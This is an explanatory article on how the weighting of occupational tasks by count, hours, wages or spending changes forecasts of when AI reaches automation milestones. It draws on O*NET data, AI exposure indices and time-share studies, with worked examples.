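# How the weighting of tasks changes forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

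## What a task weight is and how it enters a forecast

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will match people at their work, or when the consequences will change the world. Because AI systems do some kinds of work well and others badly, many forecasters predict the year in which AI will be able to do a given share of the tasks people do for a living, such as 20%, half or all of them. To calculate that share, they need a rule for how much each task counts. Reviewing contracts, for example, could count the same as every other task, or in proportion to the hours lawyers spend on it, or in proportion to what those hours cost. A task's weight is the fraction of the total that it counts for. Different weights can change the year in which AI reaches half of all tasks, even if technical progress is the same.

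### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Counting tasks comes from labour economics, where economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks and study who or what performs each one. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, trace the idea to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which the economy grows as product lines pass from labour to capital. Their example is the smartphone. Producing and selling one involves designing it, making the chips and the camera, assembling it, managing the inventory and shipping it. Craft workers, low-skill workers or robots might do the assembly. In this framework, "automation" means that equipment or software takes over a task that people used to perform, so a better drill that only makes a worker faster at drilling does not count.

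Looking at tasks reveals changes in work that job titles don't show. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane that US work moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998. This shift happened overwhelmingly within occupations, while job titles and their shares of employment held steady, so someone tracking only the disappearance of whole jobs would have missed most of it.

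Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also separate a task from a task instance. For example, writing the third chapter of a particular novel is an instance of the task of writing prose. The distinction matters for forecasts because milestones concern tasks, but a test of an AI system consists of instances. Somebody therefore has to decide how many successes, on which contracts, are enough to conclude that "AI can review contracts".

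### O*NET, the usual list of tasks

Almost all empirical work of this kind takes its tasks from O*NET, a database of US occupations sponsored by the Department of Labor. The current version, 31.0, has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, a task is "core" if at least 67% of the people surveyed find it relevant to the occupation and its average importance rating is at least 3 out of 5. All other rated tasks are "supplemental".

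O*NET's *Task Ratings* file matters most for weighting. It covers 911 occupations and gives the importance, relevance and frequency of each task, with frequency on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The file doesn't record how long a task takes or what it earns, so weighting tasks by time or pay requires other data or an assumption. The ratings also vary in age. The August 2026 release updated them for 205 occupations (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026) and left most of the others unchanged.

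Even a simple count of tasks depends on how finely the list divides work. O*NET also maps its task statements to 2,087 "detailed work activities" that recur across occupations. An activity found in fifty jobs can count fifty times in the list of task statements but only once in the list of activities, and neither list obviously gives the true number of things people do at work.

The list of tasks also changes over time. New technology creates tasks as well as automating them, and Acemoglu and colleagues give computer-assisted design and programming as sources of new work. O*NET keeps a separate file of 338 "emerging tasks", which are new or revised task statements that it proposes for future surveys. Most forecasters deal with this by fixing the list at a particular year, such as 2020 or 2025. AI could then reach their milestone while people are still doing tasks that were never on the list.

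### The main weights

Count weighting gives every entry on a list the same weight. It needs no data beyond the list, and it suits anyone who cares about breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example from outside labour economics. It splits human cognition into ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and auditory processing, and gives each one 10% of a total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models lost ten points because they scored zero for storing new long-term memories. They would have lost the same ten points for a zero in auditory processing, though an employer might weight the two failures very differently.

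The time share of a task is the fraction of working hours that people spend on it. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, write it as the number of times a worker does the task in a year, multiplied by the hours each occurrence takes, divided by the worker's total hours for the year. Suppose a clerk answers five queries a day at six minutes each and writes one report a week that takes five hours. The queries outnumber the report by 25 to 1, but they take two and a half hours a week, half as long as the report. A task's importance is a different measure from its time share. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that barbers rate both cleaning instruments and cutting hair as highly important, though they surely spend far more of the day cutting hair.

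Those shares describe one job at a time. To describe an economy, a forecaster also needs employment weights, which are based on how many people work in each occupation. The median occupation in Bouquet and Sheffi's data has 19 tasks, but an occupation with more tasks doesn't necessarily employ more people. Bouquet and Sheffi therefore divide each occupation's full-time-equivalent workers among its tasks according to the task shares. If a task fills a tenth of the day in a job with a million full-time workers, it is assigned 100,000 of them.

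The wage share uses pay instead of the number of workers. Bouquet and Sheffi split each occupation's total earnings among its tasks with the same shares, so an hour of a surgeon's paperwork counts at the surgeon's hourly rate, the same as an hour of surgery. They say this is a proportional division, not an estimate of what each task is worth. Checking whether hospitals pay surgeons that much for paperwork would take data that O*NET doesn't have.

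The last kind of weight is the spending share, the fraction of total production cost that goes to a task whether people or machines do it. It equals the wage share while people do all the work. The two differ once machines take over a task, because the pay leaves the wage bill while the cost of the machine stays in total spending. If the machine is cheap and tasks are complements, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a lack of another, spending on the automated task may shrink and the tasks that still need people may take a growing part of the total. The progress that a spending share is supposed to measure can therefore change the share itself. Forecasters who want fixed weights use the shares from one base year.

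### AGI, transformative AI and automation milestones

A workable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It comes from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which the researcher Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Companies define the term differently. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Microsoft describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks, OpenAI as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and Google as being at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

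These definitions fix different parts of the calculation. OpenAI's has a weight (economic value) and a threshold (most). Google's has a threshold and covers only cognitive tasks, but it has no weight, so it is unclear whether "most" refers to kinds of task or to hours. Microsoft's needs no weight, since a system that can do everything passes under any weighting. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase "human-level intelligence" has no agreed distribution of tasks behind it and no agreed way of adding up abilities.

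The differences can span decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers with medians 69 years apart for two milestones that a layman might think were the same: machines outperforming people at every task, and the full automation of labour. Task weights cannot explain this gap, because both milestones are set at 100% of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the definitions, since the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. They add that the framing of a question can move answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

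Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Sources measure that change in different ways. One measure Davidson considers is economic growth, with the transition running from 5% a year to 30%. Growth is easy to observe, but it can lag far behind AI's capabilities if bottlenecks delay AI's use. Forecasts of AGI and transformative AI may therefore differ without either being wrong.

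A more modest milestone is the automation milestone, the date when the weighted share of tasks that AI can do reaches a stated level. "Can do" usually means that it is feasible for AI to do the task, whether or not AI has been adopted for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a threshold common in forecasting and risk work, the automation of more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, which is also based on feasibility. Davidson's test is somewhat stricter. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. For AI to readily *automate* the task, he also requires enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it now.

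### The formula

Call the weight of task *i* *w<sub>i</sub>*, and let all the weights sum to one. The share of work that AI can do by year *t* is then

**A(t) = sum of *w<sub>i</sub>* over all tasks *i* that AI can do by year *t***

and the forecast date is the first *t* at which A(t) reaches the threshold. Two kinds of information go in, and they come from different places. When AI will be able to do each task is a question about technology. How much each task counts is a decision about what to measure, and no amount of progress in AI settles it.

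Indices of AI exposure have nearly the same form as A(t), and readers easily mistake them for it. An exposure rating describes whether AI could cut the time a task takes by a stated amount, usually half. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) scores an occupation by multiplying each task's time share by its exposure and summing the results. A task gets 1 if a general AI system alone could halve the time, and ½ if doing so would require further software or integration, or would depend on understanding images. Mouchel and colleagues say the result is not the share of an occupation that will be automated. A job with a score of 60% might still need a person for every task, just for less time. To turn exposure into a milestone, a forecaster has to add a claim about when helping with a task becomes doing it.

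Two further choices accompany the weights. The first is the denominator, the total body of work from which the shares are calculated. It can be all work, only cognitive work, or only work that people could do remotely from a computer. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as motor skills. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that somebody could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. By that definition, making sense of what a plumber sees is cognitive work, but turning the wrench is not. A denominator of remote jobs would exclude the plumber entirely.

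The other choice is the threshold, commonly 20%, 50% or 100%. Davidson uses 20% as the starting point for measuring how fast the rest follows. A low threshold marks when AI begins to matter on a large scale, and a few heavily weighted tasks can determine that date. At 100%, the date depends on the last task AI learns to do.

### An invented example

Suppose all work falls into four groups, and AI becomes able to do each group all at once, in a known year. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is plausible: keeping office records involves many kinds of small task, physical work takes many hours, and analysis pays well.

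| Group of tasks | Share of task types | Share of hours | Share of wages | Year AI can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine text and records | 40% | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| Analysis and software | 20% | 25% | 40% | 3 |
| Advising and managing people | 20% | 20% | 25% | 7 |
| Physical work | 20% | 40% | 20% | 15 |

Adding the groups in order gives A(t). Weighted by count, A(t) is 40% in year 1, 60% in year 3, 80% in year 7 and 100% in year 15. Weighted by hours, it is 15%, 40%, 60% and 100% in those years, and weighted by wages, it is 15%, 55%, 80% and 100%.

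| Milestone | By count | By hours | By wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of work | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 50% of work | Year 3 | Year 7 | Year 3 |
| 80% of work | Year 7 | Year 15 | Year 7 |
| 100% of work | Year 15 | Year 15 | Year 15 |

In this example, the 80% milestone comes eight years later when tasks are weighted by hours than when they are weighted by wages, even though the assumptions about technology are the same. The gap arises because physical work makes up 40% of hours but only 20% of wages and 20% of task types. AI can therefore reach 80% of wages or task types without doing physical work, but not 80% of hours. The threshold can also change which weightings produce the same date. At 50%, weighting by wages and counting task types both give year 3. At 60%, weighting by wages and weighting by hours both give year 7.

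Weights don't affect the bottom row, where the threshold is all tasks, unless a weight is zero. The date is that of the last task to be automated, whether that task counts for 40% of the total or 0.01%. A weight of zero removes the task from the denominator. Limiting the example to cognitive work gives physical work zero weight and brings full automation forward from year 15 to year 7. It also moves the partial milestones, because the remaining shares have to sum to one again. Routine text and records rise from 40% to 50% of task types, and the 50% milestone by count falls in year 1 instead of year 3. A forecaster interested only in AI research makes the same kind of choice on a larger scale, giving zero weight to nearly everything in O*NET. Thresholds just short of 100% have a similar but milder effect. "More than 90% of roles" lets the forecaster ignore the hardest tenth of the work, and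 the weights determine which tasks fit into that tenth.

### From a gap in shares to a gap in years

Studies of tasks mostly report gaps in percentage points, and a forecast needs years. The conversion is short. Suppose one weighting reaches the threshold in a certain year, and in that year a second weighting is still *g* percentage points below it. If the second share rises by *r* points a year from then on, it arrives about *g*/*r* years later:

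**shift in years ≈ gap in shares ÷ yearly rise in the share**

In the example, the count reaches 40% in year 1, when the share by hours is 15%, a gap of 25 points. The share by hours rises by 25 points over the next two years, or 12.5 a year, so the rule gives a delay of two years, which matches the table. The rule is less accurate at the 80% milestone. The share by hours is 20 points short in year 7 and rises by 40 points over the next eight years, an average of 5 a year, so the rule gives a delay of four years. The table shows eight, because in the example robots take over all physical work at once in year 15. If they took it over in even steps from year 7 to year 15, the share by hours would reach 80% in year 11, as the rule predicts. With thousands of separate tasks, the steps are usually small enough for the rule to work, but it would fail if a single breakthrough opened up a whole class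 of work.

The speed of progress matters as much as the gap between weightings. A 20-point gap puts two forecasts five years apart if the share rises by 4 points a year, but only one year apart if it rises by 20. If every date in the example arrived in half the time, the eight years between hours and wages at the 80% milestone would become four, with every weight unchanged. So people who expect very rapid progress have less reason to argue about weights when forecasting dates. The relevant rate, *r*, is the one just below the threshold. If the share rises quickly while AI takes over office work and then slows at physical work, its average rate is high but *r* is low near the 80% milestone by hours.

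## Studies of O*NET tasks: counting tasks or counting the time they take

Before researchers can combine jobs into an estimate for the whole economy, they have to decide how much each task counts within a job. O*NET lists the tasks an actuary or a massage therapist does, but not how long each one takes, so researchers have weighted the tasks in different ways. Changing the weights moves the share of work exposed to AI by more than 50 percentage points for some jobs, though in other studies it makes almost no difference.

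### From task ratings to a score for a job

Much of the recent work builds on ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in 2024. Human raters and GPT-4 separately rated 19,265 O*NET tasks on whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time each one takes by at least half with no loss of quality. They labelled a task E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if it would need extra software built on top of it, including tools that handle images, and E0 if even that would not be enough.

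To score an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues count each E1 task as 1, each E2 task as 0.5 and each E0 task as 0, a scale that Mouchel and colleagues later adopted. They then average these values, giving core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks a weight of 0.5. For example, a job with ten core tasks and four supplemental ones has a total weight of 12. If three core tasks are E1, two supplemental tasks are E2 and the rest are E0, the job's score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 12, or 29%.

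The amount of credit given to E2 has a large effect on the results. By the human ratings, the average occupation scores 14% with no credit for E2, 30% with half credit and 46% with full credit. Using the GPT-4 labels, Mouchel and colleagues recalculated how many US workers are in occupations that score above 50%, and got 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that data can't determine the right amount, because it depends on how much an index of present exposure should count software that doesn't exist yet.

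### Importance, frequency and time

The core and supplemental weights are crude because two core tasks count equally even if one takes all morning and the other takes a minute. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list ten earlier ways of weighting tasks within a job and find no consensus on how to do it.

Importance is a common choice of weight, since O*NET already publishes an average rating from 1 to 5 for most tasks. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock used it in 2018 when they scored occupations for their suitability for machine learning. But the survey doesn't define "importance" for workers, and the scale is narrow, so a task rated 5 counts only 1.67 times as much as a task rated 3. In *Working with AI* (2025), Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues instead raise 2 to the power of the importance rating and multiply the result by the share of workers who find the task relevant. If two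 tasks are equally relevant, one rated 5 then counts four times as much as one rated 3. They chose this formula on the intuition that the five points cover a very broad range.

Other researchers use frequency, or how often workers do a task. Michael Webb averaged frequency, importance and relevance in a 2020 study, while Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger multiplied frequency by importance as a stand-in for time. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic asked a language model what share of their time workers spend on each task. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Tamkin and McCrory checked whether differently worded prompts gave consistent answers, but didn't compare the answers with outside data.

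A made-up example of a barber shows how much these weights can differ. The barber does ten haircuts a day at 30 minutes each, cleans the instruments ten times at three minutes each, and handles five bookings at five minutes each. Haircuts and cleaning are each rated 5 for importance, and bookings are rated 3. Only the bookings are exposed to AI.

| Weight | Cutting hair | Cleaning instruments | Bookings (exposed) |
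|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Importance | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| Frequency | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Frequency × importance | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| Time | 85% | 8% | 7% |

The job is a third exposed if all tasks count equally and 7% exposed if they are weighted by time. Weighting by any of the O*NET ratings gives a figure far from 7%, because none of the ratings reflects that a haircut takes ten times as long as a cleaning. The real data have a similar problem. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives barbers "reasonably high exposure", which they call a curious result of not weighting tasks by importance.

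### Turning survey answers into task shares

Bouquet and Sheffi estimate each task's share of work time from its frequency alone. O*NET first asks workers whether a task is part of their job, and only those who say yes report how often they do it. The published frequencies therefore leave out workers who never do the task, so Bouquet and Sheffi add them back. For example, if 80% of workers do a task, half of them daily and half more than once a week, then 40% of all workers do it daily, 40% do it more than once a week and 20% never do it.

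The next step converts each answer into a number of times a year, based on a working year of 260 days or 2,080 hours.

| Survey answer | Times a year |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| Yearly or less | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 |
| More than monthly | 24 |
| More than weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times daily | 780 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

In the example, the average worker does the task about 146 times a year (0.4 × 260 + 0.4 × 104 + 0.2 × 0). The task's share of the job is its yearly count divided by the total yearly count for all the job's tasks. Because Bouquet and Sheffi have no data on how long tasks take, they assume that every instance of every task within a job takes the same amount of time.

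They give farm labour contractors, who recruit and supervise crews of farm workers, as an illustration:

| Task | Times a year | Share of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise contracted employees | 471 | 24.1% |
| Employ foremen to deal with workers | 354 | 18.1% |
| Pay wages | 343 | 17.5% |
| Provide food, water and sanitation | 287 | 14.6% |
| Recruit and hire workers | 246 | 12.6% |
| Supply tools | 142 | 7.3% |
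| Direct and transport workers to sites | 116 | 5.9% |

The estimate of paying wages 343 times a year seems high, and it has a standard error of 168. The top of the scale may partly explain this, since one worker in ten answering "hourly or more" would alone add 208 to the yearly average. The shares also depend on the assumption that every instance of a task takes the same time. If a spell of supervising took three times as long as an instance of any other task, supervision would rise from 24% of the job to 49%, and paying wages would fall to 12%.

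Bouquet and Sheffi tested how much the shares depend on the frequency scale and on task length. Replacing the yearly counts with a much flatter scale, in which "hourly" counts only 100 times as much as "yearly", barely changed the shares. The original shares explained 97% of the variation in the new ones. With a scale based on a 365-day year, the figure fell to 67%. To test task length, they assumed that non-routine tasks, which need judgement or adaptation, take longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long. They conclude that frequency is the "dominant signal", since their frequency scale runs from 1 to 2,080 and they think it unlikely that one task takes more than ten times as long as another.

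Their division of national employment and pay among tasks rests on these shares, so it matters whether frequency really does stand in for time.

### Estimating how long each instance takes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to estimate the missing durations. They first asked a language model for the hours directly, but its answers, combined with the O*NET frequencies, added up to more hours than people work. They therefore asked it the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer to do once.

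The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to compare every pair of tasks within each of 876 occupations. They discarded pairs that it rated equal or left undecided, and any answer to which it assigned a probability below 70%. They then ranked the tasks with Copeland's method, a voting rule that orders candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. The whole process cost $250.

To turn the ranking into hours, they used a linear program, a standard technique for finding the best values for a set of unknowns that have to satisfy several linear constraints. The unknowns are the hours that one instance of each task takes. The main constraint is that the working day has to add up:

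**sum over all tasks of (instances per day × hours per instance) = 7 hours**

They chose seven hours instead of eight to leave room for breaks and for work that O*NET doesn't list. Each task must also take longer than the one ranked just below it by at least a fixed margin. If several solutions satisfy these constraints, the program picks the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest tasks.

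A ranking contains much less information than a set of durations. Suppose a clerk answers five queries and writes one report each day, and the report takes longer than a query. If a query takes 69 minutes and the report takes 75, the day lasts seven hours and queries fill 82% of it. If a query takes six minutes and the report takes six and a half hours, the day still lasts seven hours, but queries fill only 7% of it. The minimum margin and the preference for a large gap narrow the possibilities, but both are choices by the researchers, not evidence about how long reports take.

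The constraints often couldn't all hold at once, because the required margins can add up to more than seven hours in a job with many frequent tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore dropped ranking constraints, starting with the shortest task, until a solution existed. They had to do so for at least one task in 64% of occupations. The most different alternative they found was on average 1.5 hours away from the reported solution, measured across all of a job's tasks together, and about six hours away in the worst case. A version of the program that made the shares as even as possible gave similar exposure results. These checks show that the constraints leave fairly little room for other answers in most occupations, but the answer could still be wrong if the ranking or the margin is.

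The ranking has some independent support. The researchers recruited human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives, and kept 10 or 11 workers in each group after screening for careless answers. The workers compared pairs of tasks from their own occupation, and the researchers combined the answers into one ranking per occupation. They compared each ranking with the program's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when they agree on none.

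| Occupation | Program and combined workers | Average individual worker and combined workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Secretaries | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Lawyers | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Software developers | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A tau of 0.50 means that the rankings agree on about three pairs in four, and 0.66 on about five in six. The program therefore does about as well as a typical worker, although the result for customer service representatives narrowly misses statistical significance. But the workers only said which task takes longer, not how many hours they spend on each, so the study supports the order of the durations but not the time shares. All five occupations also consist mainly of office work, and some of the largest changes in exposure are in jobs that don't.

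The estimates also correlate moderately with Tamkin and McCrory's time shares (rank correlation 0.55). This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the shares also come from a language model and because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their 70% cut-off partly for giving the highest correlation with the shares.

### What changes when time replaces the count

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how time weights affect exposure by changing the weights while keeping the task ratings fixed. Their ratings come from an updated version of the 2023 rubric, so the scores differ somewhat from those in the original study. The table compares the core and supplemental weights with the new time shares.

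| Occupation | Exposed share, core and supplemental weights | Exposed share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Economists | 44% | 88% |
| Telemarketers | 90% | 86% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 80% | 68% |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |

The drop for massage therapists occurs because AI could help with treatment plans, records and referrals, which are separate entries on the O*NET list, but therapists spend most of the day on other things. Forest workers have exposed tasks such as keeping tallies of trees, but they spend far more time operating bulldozers and cutting trees. Weighting by time has the opposite effect for actuaries. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that actuaries spend most of their hours analysing statistics and calculating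 premiums, which are more exposed than other tasks on their list, such as negotiating terms, explaining contract changes and testifying before public agencies.

Weighting tasks by the time they take lowers measured exposure to AI for most jobs and raises it for the most exposed ones. Counting tasks equally therefore tends to overstate how much of a typical job AI could speed up, and to understate it for jobs built around a few long analytical tasks.

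The change also replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, but none of the 25 least exposed. Nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs, including telemarketers, travel agents and bookkeeping clerks. Actuaries, economists, statisticians and computer programmers are among the occupations that replace them. The list overstates the change for some jobs, though. Bookkeeping clerks drop out even though their score rises from 76% to 80%, because the score needed to make the top 25 rises from 73% to 87%. Telemarketers drop out after their score falls by only four points.

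For a forecast, an occupation's score matters more than its rank. Suppose a milestone requires AI to speed up at least half of the work in an occupation. Actuaries have already passed it if work is measured by time, but not if it is measured by the core and supplemental count. Massage therapists are close to it by that count but far from it by time.

### Does frequency stand in for time?

Bouquet and Sheffi disagree with Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues about how informative task frequency is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked each job's tasks by frequency and compared the result with their own figures for the share of time each task takes. The two rankings had a statistically significant correlation in only 131 of 876 occupations. The average tau in those occupations was −0.32, so more frequent tasks tended to take up less of the day. Importance correlated significantly with time share in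 504 occupations, with an average tau of 0.47 among them. When they used importance multiplied by frequency, for core tasks only, the correlation was significant in 575 occupations and the average tau was 0.61. The core and supplemental labels explained only 1.3% of the variation in time.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Bouquet and Sheffi adjusted their own frequency shares by giving every non-routine task the same extra length. They didn't test the case where the rarest tasks are also the longest, which is where counting instances would be most misleading. They also pooled tasks from all occupations. A task in a job with seven listed tasks will usually have a larger share than one in a job with forty, whichever weights are used, and this probably raises the agreement between the two sets of weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared tasks within each job,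 which is a harder test and closer to what matters for a job's exposure score.

The argument that frequency varies far more than duration also holds better for some jobs than for others. Dental hygienists clean deposits from teeth about six times a day and run community health clinics about once every thousand days, so no plausible difference in duration would make the clinics take up more of their time. But among farm labour contractors, the most frequent task is only about four times as common as the least frequent, well within the tenfold range that Bouquet and Sheffi allow for duration. In such a job, the unmeasured durations could easily reverse the ranking of tasks by total time.

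Neither team has observed how people spend their hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find that frequency is a poor guide to time, but they compare frequency with their own estimate of time, which depends on GPT-5.2's ranking and the linear program. Bouquet and Sheffi suggest calibrating durations with time-use data such as the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spend their day. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say its categories are too broad for individual work tasks. Settling the question would probably take a new survey that asks workers how long they spend on each O*NET task.

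Until then, it's reasonable to trust the direction of the changes more than their exact size. Bouquet and Sheffi warn that their method may give too little weight to "deep work" that people do rarely but for long stretches. An actuary's analysis may well be such work, so the 89% figure for actuaries is much less certain than the claim that counting tasks understates their exposure.

### When the weights barely matter

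Some researchers have changed the task weights and found almost no effect. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) recalculated the 2018 machine-learning scores of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock. Scores weighted by task importance had a correlation of 0.986 with equally weighted scores, so Steele and Cruz used equal weights, which let them cover 923 occupations instead of 659. Eloundou and colleagues also tried importance weights and found no significant change in their results.

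A little algebra shows when this should happen. For any one job, the effect of moving from equal weights to another set is exactly

**change in score = correlation between weight and exposure × relative spread of the weights × spread of exposure**

The spreads are standard deviations across the job's tasks, and the relative spread of the weights is their standard deviation divided by their mean. If any of the three terms is close to zero, the weights hardly matter.

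Importance ratings vary little relative to their average. Suppose half of a job's tasks are exposed, which gives exposure a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation between weight and exposure is also 0.5. If importance ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, their relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) is 0.125, and weighting by importance moves the job's score 3 percentage points from its equal-weight value. Time shares can be much more uneven. With a relative spread of 1, they would move the same score 25 points. The result from Steele and Cruz is therefore good evidence that importance and equal weights are interchangeable for those scores, but it isn't evidence about time. The scores also predate today's language models.

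Exposure seems to vary widely between tasks within the same job. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job advertisements and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task AI could do. Differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in exposure, so the choice of weights could change an individual role's score considerably.

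Even so, the main employment result of Ledingham and colleagues held up under different task weights. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, a one-standard-deviation increase in a role's average exposure was associated with about 10% fewer job postings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that weighting tasks by time barely changed which skills were associated with high exposure. Studies like these measure patterns across hundreds of occupations, so errors in individual scores partly cancel out.

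New weights can change a forecast even when the old and new scores are highly correlated. If the new weights lowered every occupation's score by 10 points, the correlation would be exactly 1, but every occupation would reach a 50% threshold later. According to Steele and Cruz, an early study by Massenkoff and McCrory, which combined exposure ratings with records of how people use Anthropic's AI, also found that time weights made little difference. What this result implies for forecasts also depends on whether the study tested the order of the occupations or the level of their scores.

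### Why an exposure score has no date

Eloundou and colleagues say they don't predict when language models will develop or be adopted. Their E1 label covers what a 2023 model could speed up, and their E2 label covers what future software could add, with no date for when that software would be built. To turn an exposure score into a year, a forecaster needs to know how fast the exposed share is rising.

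Calculating that rate from two studies made a few years apart can give nonsensical results. In the 2026 index by Mouchel and colleagues, the version calibrated to data on AI use puts paralegals at 86%, up from 53% in the 2023 ratings, a rise of 11 points a year. But the same comparison shows court reporters falling from 96% to 21%, and AI didn't get that much worse at court reporting. The newer index has different raters, a different rubric and additional evidence about each task, so the change mixes progress in AI with changes in measurement.

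Changing the rater can alter exposure estimates more than several years of AI progress does. Ledingham and colleagues cite a study in which three leading AI models applied the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* word for word, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. To estimate a usable rate of progress, researchers would need to rate the same tasks repeatedly by the same method, changing only the AI system under consideration. Mouchel and colleagues plan to publish dated releases of their index that researchers can compare task by task, which could eventually help.

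A forecaster who has an estimate of how fast exposure is rising can convert the gap between two weightings into years. For massage therapists the gap is 28 points, or seven years if the exposed share of their time rises by 4 points a year. But most of the remaining time presumably goes to massage itself, which better language models won't speed up much. The rate could stay near zero until robots can give massages, even if AI quickly gets better at writing treatment plans.

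Even if an exposure score came with a date, it would measure time saved, not automation. If AI halves the time each exposed task takes, an actuary with 89% exposure saves about 45% of the working day, and a massage therapist with 16% exposure saves 8%.

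## Adding up the economy: workers, hours or wages

To turn scores for occupations into a national figure, a forecaster averages them, weighting each occupation by the number of people who work in it, the hours they work or the wages they earn. Weighting by workers differs from weighting by hours mainly because some people work part-time. Bouquet and Sheffi measure labour in full-time equivalents, which are total yearly hours divided by 2,080. The 139.5 million US employees in their 2024 data equal 128.0 million full-time workers. Switching from hours to wages usually makes a bigger difference, because hourly pay varies far more from person to person than hours do.

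The two shares are related by a simple formula:

**share of wages = share of hours × (hourly pay for this work ÷ average hourly pay)**

If a lawyer earns four times as much per hour as a care worker, an hour of legal work counts four times as much as an hour of care under wage weights, but the two count equally under hour weights. Wage weights therefore favour well-paid cognitive work such as law, analysis and management, while employment weights, whether in workers or hours, favour manual and care work, because many people do it for low pay.

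### US totals for 2024

Bouquet and Sheffi combined their task shares with 2024 data on jobs and earnings, and with GPT-4's task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*. The table shows the share of labour and pay under each of the three ratings. The task-count column uses the same ratings on a longer list of about 18,200 tasks, from Mouchel and colleagues.

| GPT-4's rating | Share of tasks | Share of labour | Share of pay |
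|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | 44% | 42.9% | 33.6% |
| Exposed to a chatbot alone | 14% | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Exposed through software built on language models | 42% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

Counting tasks gives nearly the same national totals as weighting them by labour, although the two methods can give very different results for a single job. Weighting by pay moves about nine percentage points from unexposed work to work that AI could speed up with the right software, because the latter pays on average 56% more per hour.

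Dividing the same labour by kind of task makes the reason clearer. Bouquet and Sheffi used a language model to sort the tasks into six kinds.

| Kind of task | Share of labour | Share of pay | Pay relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and other non-routine thinking | 22.8% | 30.1% | 1.32 |
| Managing, advising and persuading people | 22.2% | 26.9% | 1.21 |
| Routine cognitive work, such as data entry | 26.2% | 23.0% | 0.88 |
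| Non-routine manual work, such as repairs and driving | 12.8% | 9.3% | 0.73 |
| Care and in-person service | 5.4% | 3.6% | 0.67 |
| Routine manual work, such as sorting goods | 10.7% | 7.1% | 0.66 |

Weighting by wages lowers the unexposed share by 9.3 points, and 8.5 of those points come from manual work, including care and service. Manual work makes up 29% of labour but only 20% of pay, and GPT-4 rated about 94% of that labour unexposed. The remaining 0.8 points come from unexposed cognitive work, which pays only slightly less than average.

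Weighting tasks by hours or by wages gives almost the same total for the work a chatbot can speed up by itself. Two-thirds of the labour in that category is routine cognitive work, which pays below the average, but most of the rest is analysis, which pays well above it, so the differences roughly cancel out.

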